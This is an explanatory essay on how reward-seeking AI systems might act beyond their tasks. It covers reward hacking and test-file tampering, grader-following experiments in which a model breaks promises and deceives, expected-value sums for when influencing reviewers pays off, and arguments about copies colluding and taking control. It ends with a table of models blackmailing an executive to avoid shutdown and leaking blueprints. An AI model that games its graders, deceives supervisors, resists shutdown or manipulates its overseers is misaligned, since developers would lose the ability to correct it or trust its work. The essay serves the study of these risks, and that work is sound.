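# How an Internet-Connected AI System Could Seek Reward by Influencing Companies, Governments, Safety Tests and Its Own Servers

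## What reward is, and what it means for an AI system in use to pursue it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training process changes the system so that it does more of what scored well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. Developers now use this method to teach language models mathematics and programming.

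An AI system can raise its reward by doing its task better or, in principle, by acting on the people, companies and computers that decide what scores well. A system with an internet connection can reach a great many of them. Whether any system would act on them in this way depends first on what reward is and what it could mean to pursue reward after training ends.

### How a score changes a model

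A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's *weights*, and training adjusts them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills.

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit a program without a person directing each step. Suppose its developer gives it the exercise of repairing a payroll program that crashes on leap days. The agent takes forty actions and submits a repair. A test program then runs twenty automated checks on the repaired code, and a human reviewer reads the change and rates it between 0 and 1. The developer averages the fraction of checks passed with the reviewer's rating, so a repair that passes eighteen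 checks and is rated 0.7 gets a reward of 0.8. Whatever assigns the score is called the *grader*. Here the grader is the test program and the reviewer together, but it can also be another AI model.

The agent attempts the same exercise several times, with an average score of, say, 0.6. The training software then changes the weights slightly, so that the actions in the attempt that scored 0.8 become more probable and the actions in an attempt that scored 0.3 become less probable. Over many thousands of exercises, these small changes add up to a skill.

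The forty actions share one reward, so they form one *episode*, as Alex Mallen defines the term in *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An episode need not match a conversation. If the developer then asks the agent to find mistakes in its own repair, and scores that review separately, the review is a second episode. An agent that cared only about the reward for its current episode would then have no reason to hide the faults in its earlier work. Several agents working in separate conversations can also be part of one episode, if their work earns a joint score.

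In the basic version of the method, the training software strengthens each action in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of the episode. With no discount (γ = 1), every action then has the same return, so the step that fixed the leap-day bug and a step that only misled the reviewer get equal credit, and training strengthens both.

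None of this requires the agent to have any notion of a score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and argued that the agent need not come to value reward itself. Whether training sometimes produces agents that aim at reward is an empirical question.

*Training* is the stage that changes the model's weights. In *testing*, the developer again sets exercises and scores them, usually without changing the weights, to learn what the model can do and decide whether to release it. *Deployment* is the use of the model for real work, as when a hospital asks the coding agent to fix its rota software. Each stage can have a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, lists a scoring model in training, an evaluation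 grader in testing and a monitor in deployment. Only the scoring model in training gives reward in the strict sense. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents that take many steps in varied real settings blur the boundaries between these stages, and tests before release are a poor guide to what such agents will do.

### Four ways to a higher score

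The coding agent can get more reward by doing better work. For example, if it changes the payroll program to handle leap days, more checks pass and the reviewer finds fewer problems.

An agent can also score higher by making a better impression. The repair is no better than before, but the agent's covering note describes it confidently and leaves out the part the agent never managed to fix. Similarly, code can pass automated checks by returning the right answers for the particular dates they test, yet fail on every other date. Current models do both. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Mallen published in May 2026, lists writing test answers into code and playing down problems among the things AI systems "routinely" do to score well.

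The agent can also raise the score without changing the repair, by editing the file where the test program stores its results so that the file shows twenty passes.

The fourth way is a change in who sets the score and how. The developer might replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one, or drop the checks that the agent tends to fail, and the agent might have influenced that decision. A lenient reviewer helps with every later repair, while a flattering note helps with only one, but to get a lenient reviewer the agent has to go beyond the payroll program and involve itself in the company's affairs. This fourth way is the subject here. A *route* is any means of raising reward, or the chance of staying in use, by acting on people, institutions or machines outside the task.

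*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), divides the reward process into three parts: the function that computes the reward, the information that reaches this function, and the channel through which people update it. An agent could interfere with any of these. In one invented example, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which keeps its reward at the maximum. The paper also relays a hypothesis that existing social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to collect more "likes", in which case the system would be raising its score by changing the people who provide it.

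### Hacking, tampering and seeking

*Reward hacking* is scoring well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task; *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. *Reward tampering* is changing the process that produces or records the score. *Reward-seeking* is choosing behaviour according to what the system believes its grader rewards. Calling a system reward-seeking is a claim about why it acted, while the other two terms describe what it did.

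A system can reward hack without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that adds a "skip" label to difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. An older example is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. The agent had no concept of a grader, but it circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

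Seeking without hacking is harder to spot. Suppose the coding agent writes a sound repair and an honest note because it expects the reviewer to check for both. Its output would look the same as that of an agent whose aim is a working payroll. The difference shows only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In one test, Højmark and colleagues requested an odd number but attached data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training, reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often this happens.

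Tampering alone would occur if one of the twenty checks were wrong and the agent corrected it without permission. The agent would have raised its score by changing the process that produces it, but the correction would be sound, and the agent might have treated the faulty check as just another bug.

Real cases often combine hacking and tampering. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks with a reward that depended only on passing the tests, and both learned to rewrite the test files. Terminology also varies. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from "gaming" a reward function, and Anthropic has a separate term, specification gaming, for satisfying the letter of the training without its spirit. Others call all of it hacking. Whether a system seeks reward matters most for routes through a company's staff or a government. Coding exercises can produce a habit of skipping tests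 even in a system that doesn't seek reward, but it is hard to see how they could produce a habit of influencing a company's choice of reviewers unless the system somewhere represents who sets its score.

### What is left to seek after deployment

Suppose the developer now sells the coding agent, and the hospital puts it to work. No reviewer rates the result for the developer, and the weights stay fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) want to change this usual arrangement, which they call "train-then-fix" in *Position*. They note that most language model companies train on fixed collections of data and release new models every few months. If the agent learned in training to pursue reward, it is unclear what it would pursue at the hospital.

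Højmark and colleagues treat grader approval as undefined when there is no grader. They use "grader" broadly enough to include a monitor that watches the agent at the hospital, which resolves part of the problem, but plenty of deployed work has no monitor whose verdict matters to the agent. Mallen wrote of "genuine ambiguity" in the January Redwood Research essay. In May he called the behaviour of such a system "quite underdetermined", perhaps even from the system's own point of view.

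Some AI systems continue to be trained after release. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on the reactions of paying users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into reward, adjusts the weights, runs its tests, and releases the next version, as often as every five hours. If a system trained this way sought reward, it would be seeking a real score that depends on how its users respond.

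Composer has already found shortcuts in this arrangement. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. It edited less and less until Cursor changed the reward. Both are cases of hacking in real use, but they do not establish seeking, because training would strengthen an action that avoids a penalty whether or not the model knew the penalty existed.

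A second answer, which applies even when the weights are fixed, is that the system may treat the job as though it were still in training. Developers make training exercises as much like real work as they can, so a hospital's rota software and an exercise about rota software may look much alike to the system. Mallen distinguishes two versions of this behavior. A "conditioning" agent that sees a 5% chance that it is in training acts as if it were certainly in training, and writes its code for the reviewer it imagines. A "non-conditioning" agent with the same estimate weights its pursuit of reward in proportion to that 5%, so its other motives, good or bad, decide most of what it does.

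Mallen argues that training favors the first version, because an agent that slackens whenever it wrongly believes it is deployed will score worse in training. He adds that this pressure may be weak if nothing in training ever looks as convincingly real as deployment does. The evidence on that point is changing, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A conditioning agent would also be unlikely to try to influence a real company, because the grader it imagines is probably the one from its training, which in a coding exercise is a test program.

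The third answer is that a system might end up pursuing its own continued use instead of a score. Mallen calls such a system a *deployment influence-seeker*. It wants to be the one doing the work, even if that means less reward now. It is one type of *fitness-seeker*, his term for systems that want reward, reinforcement of their actions, or continued use. The missing reviewer at the hospital doesn't matter to a deployment influence-seeker, which cares whether the hospital keeps the agent and whether the developer replaces it with a newer model. Managers, customers and regulators make those decisions, so of the three answers this one gives a system the most direct reason to influence people and institutions. This answer also has the least evidence behind it, as Mallen describes idealised types and thinks it far from certain that training will produce any of them.

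A system that finds no reward to pursue might instead fall back on other motives, or might reflect on what it wants and settle on goals its developer could not have predicted. The July 2026 list *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the team that ran the o3 experiments, treats the question as open. It warns that a model that has learned to please graders who want good conduct may not behave as well in a setting without a clear grader. The team suspects that current models seek approval for its own sake rather than as a means to another goal, but its results fit either explanation. The difference matters for deployment because a system that sought approval as a means to another goal would still have that goal when the grading stopped.

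### Three grades of evidence

Public claims about routes have very different kinds of support, so it helps to grade them. A route is *argued only* when the case for it consists only of reasoning, as with the machine that writes its own update. It has appeared in a *staged test* when a model took it in a situation researchers invented. In one well-known test, a model playing a stock trader in a simulated company traded on inside information and tried to cover it up. A route is *observed in operation* when it happened in a real event that nobody set up to look for it. Composer's broken commands were observed in operation, though they were a shortcut within the task and not a route in the sense used here. Everitt and colleagues similarly labelled their examples real, partially real or hypothetical.

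Dharna and colleagues exclude most staged demonstrations from their collection of surprising AI behaviour, and keep to cases that turned up while researchers were working on something else. That rule is sensible for a catalogue of events, but a staged test can show what a model will do in a situation too dangerous to wait for. However, the model may recognise that the test is staged. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which a model identifies a stated grader preference as a trap and sides with the developer's leadership, which is little evidence of what it would do unobserved. Real events show that a system did something, but usually not why, so a route can be observed in operation while the claim that the system was seeking reward still rests on argument alone.

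## Why seeking reward could lead a system to act outside its task

Suppose the coding agent that repairs payroll programs does seek reward. It is still a long way from wanting a good score to lobbying the developer for a gentler reviewer. The argument that a system would go that far needs four premises:

1. Some models choose what to do according to what they believe their grader rewards.
2. The people and machines that produce the score are part of the world the system can act on.
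3. The system's aim reaches far enough ahead for influence to pay off.
4. Influence brings more reward than the work does, even after allowing for the risk that someone notices.

If any of these claims is false for a system, that system has no reason of this kind to act outside its task. Experiments support the claim about beliefs. The case for the others is mostly theoretical, and much of it depends on how a company trains its models and what jobs it gives them.

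### Models that follow the grader

Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is seeking reward, so Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too.

A model may treat a grader preference stated in its prompt as a trap, so the researchers taught it the preference through *synthetic document finetuning*. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that present an invented fact as true, and researchers then train the model under study on them. The documents described only what the grader liked and never showed an AI system acting on that preference, because a model trained on such examples might have copied the behaviour without trying to satisfy the grader.

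One invented fact turned out to be too little. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style as well. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a particular style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set the grader against a second party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers some feature f while users prefer its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap*, in the simplest form that Højmark and colleagues give, is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

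grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

For example, f might be a compact way of building a list in Python, and not-f a longer loop that does the same job. If the first copy writes the compact form in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that always sided with users would have a negative gap. For most comparisons the team used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate p, because a rate near 0% can barely fall and a rate near 100% can barely rise. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is as large as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

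The team measured four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages) from the o3 run without safety training. For each checkpoint, it finetuned 36 separate models to cover three harmless features of coding style, all six pairings of four parties, and both directions of each conflict. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader, but changed comparatively little in the others. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, because that would have made them more responsive to users and leadership too.

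The rise was steep on short Python problems, but it was smaller and sometimes uncertain on exercises where the model worked as an agent, and the researchers don't know why. The evidence is weakest for long agentic work, which is what a system would be doing if it tried to influence a company.

Coding style is not a moral matter, so the team also ran two tests of honesty. In one, an agent could finish a programming job only by using a tool that it had to promise a supervisor never to use. A late checkpoint broke this promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in 9% when the two preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint broke it in 40% and 24% of runs in the same two conditions, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one transcript that the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint wrote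 "This is explicit deception" and went ahead. In the other test, the agent had to file a regulatory report and faced bad consequences if it filed honestly. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Only the documents in favour of honesty changed its behaviour much. The model may have already come to assume that finishing is rewarded. But the documents also often mentioned honesty and promises, which may by itself have lowered the rate of promise-breaking.

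To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers applied the method to models with known habits. Redwood Research supplied the two models that had learned to rewrite their test files. One was a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On short Python problems, and for the compact-list feature alone, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for Redwood's version. For the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15, which is consistent with Redwood's separate impression that this model had picked up reward hacking less strongly. The method did worse with a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to how they trained the model. They may be right, but they also say that getting reliable results took a lot of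 adjustment and that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

The evidence for a rise over training all comes from one run, and none of it concerns the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The team also had to assume that its documents changed only the intended beliefs. The biggest limitation is that the grader stayed the same in every test, and the model either went along with it or didn't. A model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader wants the job finished is obeying the grader, which is quite different from wanting a new one.

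In 2022, Alex Turner gave a reason to doubt that training would produce even this much. He imagined a robot that gets its reward when a person presses a button after it puts away some trash. Each press strengthens the computations that came just before it, such as recognising a piece of trash and gripping it. If the robot later works out that the button exists and considers pressing it, it would have no clear reason to do so, because training has strengthened its computations about trash and none about the button. Højmark and colleagues accept that an agent could collect high reward in this way without ever aiming for it.

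Whether Turner's argument covers language models depends on what a model thinks about during training. His robot is thinking about trash when the reward arrives. A language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and hidden tests before it attempts its first exercise, and may well be thinking about them. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to elicit such reasoning, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. They also relay two findings by Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training, and when researchers suppressed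 the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. If thoughts about the grader regularly precede high scores, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen those thoughts too.

Michael Cohen (2022) gives a more abstract reply in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He imagines an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. The agent can't know in advance what a new game rewards, so it has to form theories about where the points come from, test them, and then do whatever produces points. Cohen argues that an agent that scores well across a wide enough range of settings must therefore be able to seek reward deliberately, and that after finding this works in new games, it would try the same approach elsewhere.

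Cohen's opponents, whom he doesn't name but whose view is close to Turner's, answered that people handle new games by starting from a general idea of what counts as success. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same thing. His opponents also pointed out that human brains learn from reward, yet most people don't spend their lives chasing dopamine. Cohen replied that people are born with many drives they didn't learn from reward, so they are poor evidence about systems that learn from reward alone.

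Language models don't learn from reward alone. They first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and pick up ideas about the purpose of tasks long before any grader scores them. Cohen's games show that a very general agent needs the *ability* to seek reward, but a model could have that ability and seldom use it when someone asks for a payroll repair, so he goes too far in regarding the dispute as settled. The experiments support the more modest claim that some models, on some kinds of task, act on what they believe the grader wants. This tendency grew in the one training run where anyone has measured it this way.

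### A score that the system can reach

A system that follows a grader can start influencing it only if the system's actions affect the grader. Everitt and colleagues formalise this with *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent features of the world, diamonds represent the quantity the agent maximises, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. So an agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward.

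The payroll agent's reward depends on a reviewer's rating. The developer wants the agent to influence that rating through the code it repairs, but the agent might also influence it by affecting who reviews the code. If the developer picks reviewers at random from a list the agent can't affect, the agent has nothing to gain from trying to change who is chosen.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two adjustable settings determine its reward at each step t:

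Rₜ = θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with settings that wrongly reward rocks, and walking past the user corrects them. It can also flip each setting between −1 and +1 by walking onto special tiles. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 0 under the intended settings and 2 if both are set to +1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the settings stay fixed and the agent alters the reward function's input, which is like taping pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens.

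From such cases, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or with the information that reaches it. They say "may" because an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing *could* affect another. A path therefore doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive, although the absence of any path proves that it has none. This limits what a diagram can establish about a system with an internet connection, which has possible paths to almost everyone who affects its score. The system could write to the manager who appoints reviewers, or to a journalist whom the manager reads, but the diagram doesn't show whether the manager would take any notice.

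A developer might try to remove the paths by isolating or encrypting the scoring process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences. They prefer to change what the agent maximises, which is also the best objection to the premise. An agent could judge its future plans by its current reward function, even if that function may later change. Changing the function would then not make a plan score any higher.

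Even so, the agent's behavior depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that its future self will follow whatever settings are then in force, it will avoid the user in the grid, protect its mistaken settings and go on gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its present settings would govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The proof for this second design also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. That is easy to arrange in a grid but harder in a company, where other people may learn of a change in how staff score a product and act on it.

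Nobody knows whether training a language model produces anything close to either design. The analysis also concerns agents that keep learning in the same environment where their reward is computed, and Everitt and colleagues leave training on previously gathered data to later work. It therefore applies most directly to products such as Composer, which Cursor keeps retraining on users' reactions. It applies less clearly to the hospital's coding agent, whose weights are fixed.

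Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger claim in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that a sufficiently advanced agent would want to interfere. Their idealised agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose a person sends it a 1 whenever a room is clean. The agent could infer that its goal is a clean room or that its goal is the arrival of a 1. Both explanations fit the evidence so far, because the two have always occurred together. The agent could test them by arranging for a 1 to arrive while the room is dirty. It would then receive its 1, as the second explanation predicts. The person may object, but the agent learns about its goal only through the signal, which it now sends itself. According to the paper's abstract, "no observation can refute" the idea that the sending of the reward was the goal.

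This conclusion depends on six assumptions. The agent must be able to form theories about its surroundings at least as well as people can. It must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of testing which theory is right, and the drawbacks must be small. It must have no strong built-in preference for the theory its designers intended. Finally, some action available to it must make interference possible, and it must be able to outmanoeuvre the people who would try to stop it.

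The assumption about built-in preferences looks the most doubtful for language models. In the text they learn from, people who ask for a clean room generally want a clean room, and a model might bring that understanding into its training so firmly that it never seriously considers the alternative. Cohen's essay uses deliberately optimistic odds of each assumption failing, but still gives only a 10% chance that at least one would fail for every dangerously advanced agent that incautious developers might run.

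The argument also concerns systems far more capable than most routes would require. In the essay, "sufficiently advanced" means able to take over the world, and Cohen says he does not expect human-level AI to pose that danger, except by helping to build something stronger. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises his and his colleagues' view that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. An agent that seeks only a lenient reviewer would need much less power. The argument does not indicate how capable a system would have to be before it tried to change its reviewer.

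### How far ahead the aim reaches

A payroll repair could be over within the hour, but getting a company to replace a reviewer might take weeks, and changing a regulation might take years. An agent that cares only about its score for this repair gains nothing from a friendlier reviewer next month. In his January essay for Redwood Research, Mallen describes types of fitness-seeker that differ mainly in how much they take into account.

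A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* seeks only the reward that its current set of actions will share, not the reward for its next repair. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used to update its weights, it would do so, even if its current repair failed every check and the recorded score stayed low. Mallen argues that such a system could gain from overpowering people only if an episode contained enough actions to carry out the whole plan before the reward arrived, and an agent rewarded after building a single training exercise is unlikely to have that long.

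A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about Gₜ, the return on its current action. With the usual single reward at the end and no discount, Gₜ is the same at every step, so this agent behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two can behave differently if rewards arrive along the way. Suppose the developer awards up to 0.3 for a written plan at step 10 and up to 0.7 for the finished repair at step 40. At step 20, the plan's score is no longer part of the return, so the agent would gain nothing by altering it, whereas an agent that cared about the total over all forty steps still could. Mallen thinks the narrower aim may be safer, because taking over anything in one action would be close to impossible, and a takeover spread over several actions would need cooperation between them, while the agent cares only about the return on the current one. He adds that developers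 might produce such systems unintentionally, for instance by capping how much any one action can change the weights.

A *deployment influence-seeker* plans further ahead than either. Its horizon is as long as the process that decides which model stays in use, which may run until the next release or through its whole deployment. Mallen reserves the word *schemer* for a system that behaves well in training to serve some separate goal, often decades away, which is a longer horizon than an influence-seeker's.

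Mallen describes an experiment, the *honest test*, that should separate these types. The developer openly offers a system full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though it understands that the developer may then decide not to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline the offer. However, a system may not believe the offer, and training a system that fails the test may only teach it to be more suspicious next time.

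One objection to this premise is that today's training mostly rewards short exercises, so it should produce short-sighted aims. This is a good objection, and it may be decisive at present for routes through public opinion or legislation. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence (2019)* proposes short-sightedness as a safety measure. Its agent maximises expected reward only within the current episode, and its human operator stays sealed in a room with it until the episode ends, so nothing the agent sets in motion outside the room can affect the reward it maximises. An agent that has an internet connection and works for many people over several weeks has none of this protection.

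Mallen gives several reasons why a system's aims might become longer-term, one of which is that episodes could grow longer. In the May essay for Redwood Research, he considers a company that trains its models on real work and scores each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. A system trained this way might come to treat the entire deployment as one long episode.

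Selection could have a similar effect. A developer who finds a clumsy reward-seeker will probably retrain it until the bad behaviour stops. The result might be a well-behaved model, or it might be one that tries to avoid detection. The second kind would have a longer horizon, because it would have to take into account what the developer might conclude next month. Competition makes this worse, because a company that keeps finding problems must release a visibly flawed model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals.

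A system might also have mixed motives. It could mostly want reward on the current episode but slightly prefer some long-term outcome, and act on that preference whenever it can do so while giving up almost no reward. Mallen calls his analysis speculative and offers these mechanisms as possibilities to look for, without experiments that demonstrate them. They are plausible enough to make it unsafe to assume that future systems will have short horizons, but they don't establish that any present system has a long one.

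### When influence pays better than the work

Even if the payroll agent seeks reward, can affect who reviews it, and looks far enough ahead to care, it has a reason to influence that choice only if it would gain something by doing so. A made-up example shows when it would.

The agent gets a reward of 1 if the reviewer accepts its repair and 0 otherwise. It can also try to get a lenient reviewer, who accepts anything. Suppose this attempt has a 50% chance of working, a 30% chance that the developer catches the agent and deducts 1 from its reward, and a 20% chance of making no difference. If the agent spends all its effort on the attempt and hands in a useless repair, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2. If it also does the work, and has a chance p of producing a good repair, its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p − 0.3, since the quality of the repair matters only in the 50% of cases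 where the attempt fails.

| Task | Chance of a good repair | Work only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Hard | 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On the easy task the agent should just do the work. On the hard one it does slightly better by adding an attempt at influence, and on the impossible one influence is its only source of reward. In general, if q is the chance that the attempt works, c the chance of detection and k the penalty, then adding influence to honest work pays when

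(1 − p) × q > c × k

With the numbers above, this holds whenever the chance of a good repair is below 40%. If the chance of detection falls to 15%, the threshold rises to 70%. If the penalty doubles to 2, influence is never worthwhile, even on the impossible task.

So the incentive to cheat is strongest when the system can't succeed honestly. Current models show some sign of this. Mallen writes that they seem particularly likely to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can complete such tasks only by cheating or lying. Højmark and colleagues similarly designed their promise-breaking test so that an agent had to break its promise to finish the task.

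A longer horizon can make influence either more or less worthwhile. Suppose the lenient reviewer would stay for the next 100 easy repairs and accept all of them, instead of the 95% that deserve it. The attempt would then be worth 0.5 × 100 × 0.05 = 2.5 in expected reward, against an expected penalty of 0.3, so it would be worthwhile even for an agent that is good at its job. However, a system that seeks to stay in use has more to lose. If detection means that the developer withdraws it from all 100 jobs, the expected loss is 0.3 × 95 = 28.5, and the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 2.6%. This fits Mallen's expectation that influence-seekers would mostly keep quiet and behave well until they had a safe opportunity.

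The table leaves out ways to cheat that take less effort than approaching management. An agent that can't fix the payroll program could write a misleading covering note or tailor its code to the checks. While such shortcuts exist, a sensible reward-seeker would use them rather than try to influence the company's staffing. This is probably a large part of why reports of hardcoded test answers are common, unlike reports of anything more elaborate. As developers close off the shortcuts, the agent is left with doing the work, accepting a low score or looking for reward outside the task.

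Mallen raises two further objections to the idea that fitness-seekers would go to extremes. First, most of them would be easy to satisfy. If a system seeks only a high number, its developer can supply one with almost no effort, leaving the system little reason to take risks. Second, they would not cooperate with each other. A reward-seeking copy of a model gains nothing from another copy's reward, and would readily report that copy in exchange for a reward of its own. A conspiracy that needed thousands of copies to work together for months would therefore include copies willing to report it at every stage.

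He replies with an idea he calls *outcome enforcement*. People may be able to provide a system's reward easily, but the system would have to rely on them to keep doing so, possibly during a chaotic period in which companies and governments are fighting over AI. If the system became strong enough, taking control might be a more reliable way to get the same modest reward. In the inequality above, this is the case where q is close to 1 and c is close to 0. Even an agent with a 99% chance of getting what it wants by cooperating would then do slightly better by taking control to guarantee it.

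Even selfish copies might cooperate. Whichever one ended up in control of the scores could reward all the others while giving up almost nothing, so each has some reason to help. An outsider might also promise them reward in return for help. However, the copy in control has no need to reward the others once it has control, and each copy would prefer to let another take the risk of detection. Mallen thinks these obstacles are too fragile to rely on, because rewarding the others takes so little that even a slight inclination to repay favours would be enough.

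The reply is persuasive about systems that could confidently defeat any human response, but there is little in it about weaker ones. Mallen also has some doubt that such a small aim would lead directly to taking over the world, and he has reservations about whether systems that strong would still be fitness-seekers. In the near term, he is more worried that AI systems will do sloppy work, producing safety research that looks good wherever anyone can check it and is poor everywhere else.

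For systems like today's, then, the two objections are strong reasons to doubt a takeover but weaker reasons to doubt small acts of influence. A single agent stuck on an impossible repair doesn't need allies to write a persuasive message to a manager. And although its developer could easily satisfy it, in ordinary training the developer sensibly gives a failed repair a low score.

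## Influence on the staff who run and oversee a system

Several people at the coding agent's developer can change its score or end its use. A reviewer rates each repair, and an engineer writes the automated checks. A manager chooses the reviewer and decides how much the rating counts. An executive decides when a newer model takes over, and someone on the safety team reads records of the agent's work and can recommend withdrawing the agent. An agent that seeks reward would gain most from influencing the reviewer, the engineer or the manager, while a deployment influence-seeker would care more about the executive and the safety team.

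A system could try to influence any of these people by removing, threatening or persuading them. *Removal* means getting the person dismissed or transferred. Under a *threat*, the person stays in the job but faces harm if they make a decision the system is trying to prevent. *Persuasion* means changing what the person believes or wants, through honest argument or deception.

In the payroll example, influencing staff was worthwhile for the system only if it was likely enough to work and unlikely enough to be discovered. Removing a strict reviewer achieves nothing if the next one is just as strict. Threatening someone reveals the system's conduct to that person, who may report it. Persuasion is harder to notice because advising staff is a large part of these systems' purpose.

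### Blackmail at an invented company

In the best-known experiment on threats, a 2025 study, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. Nobody told the models to threaten Kyle Johnson, a new executive, but Alex learned from the emails that he was having an affair and that he planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and install another system.

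The researchers varied two conditions. In a *goal conflict*, they instructed the model to pursue an aim, usually to serve American interests, and the emails showed the company moving away from that aim. In a *replacement threat*, the emails announced the model's shutdown. A second scenario, set at a military contractor, tested whether the model would leak confidential blueprints when it received a request for them, supposedly from a rival firm that shared its aims. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each model took the harmful action.

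| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
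| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

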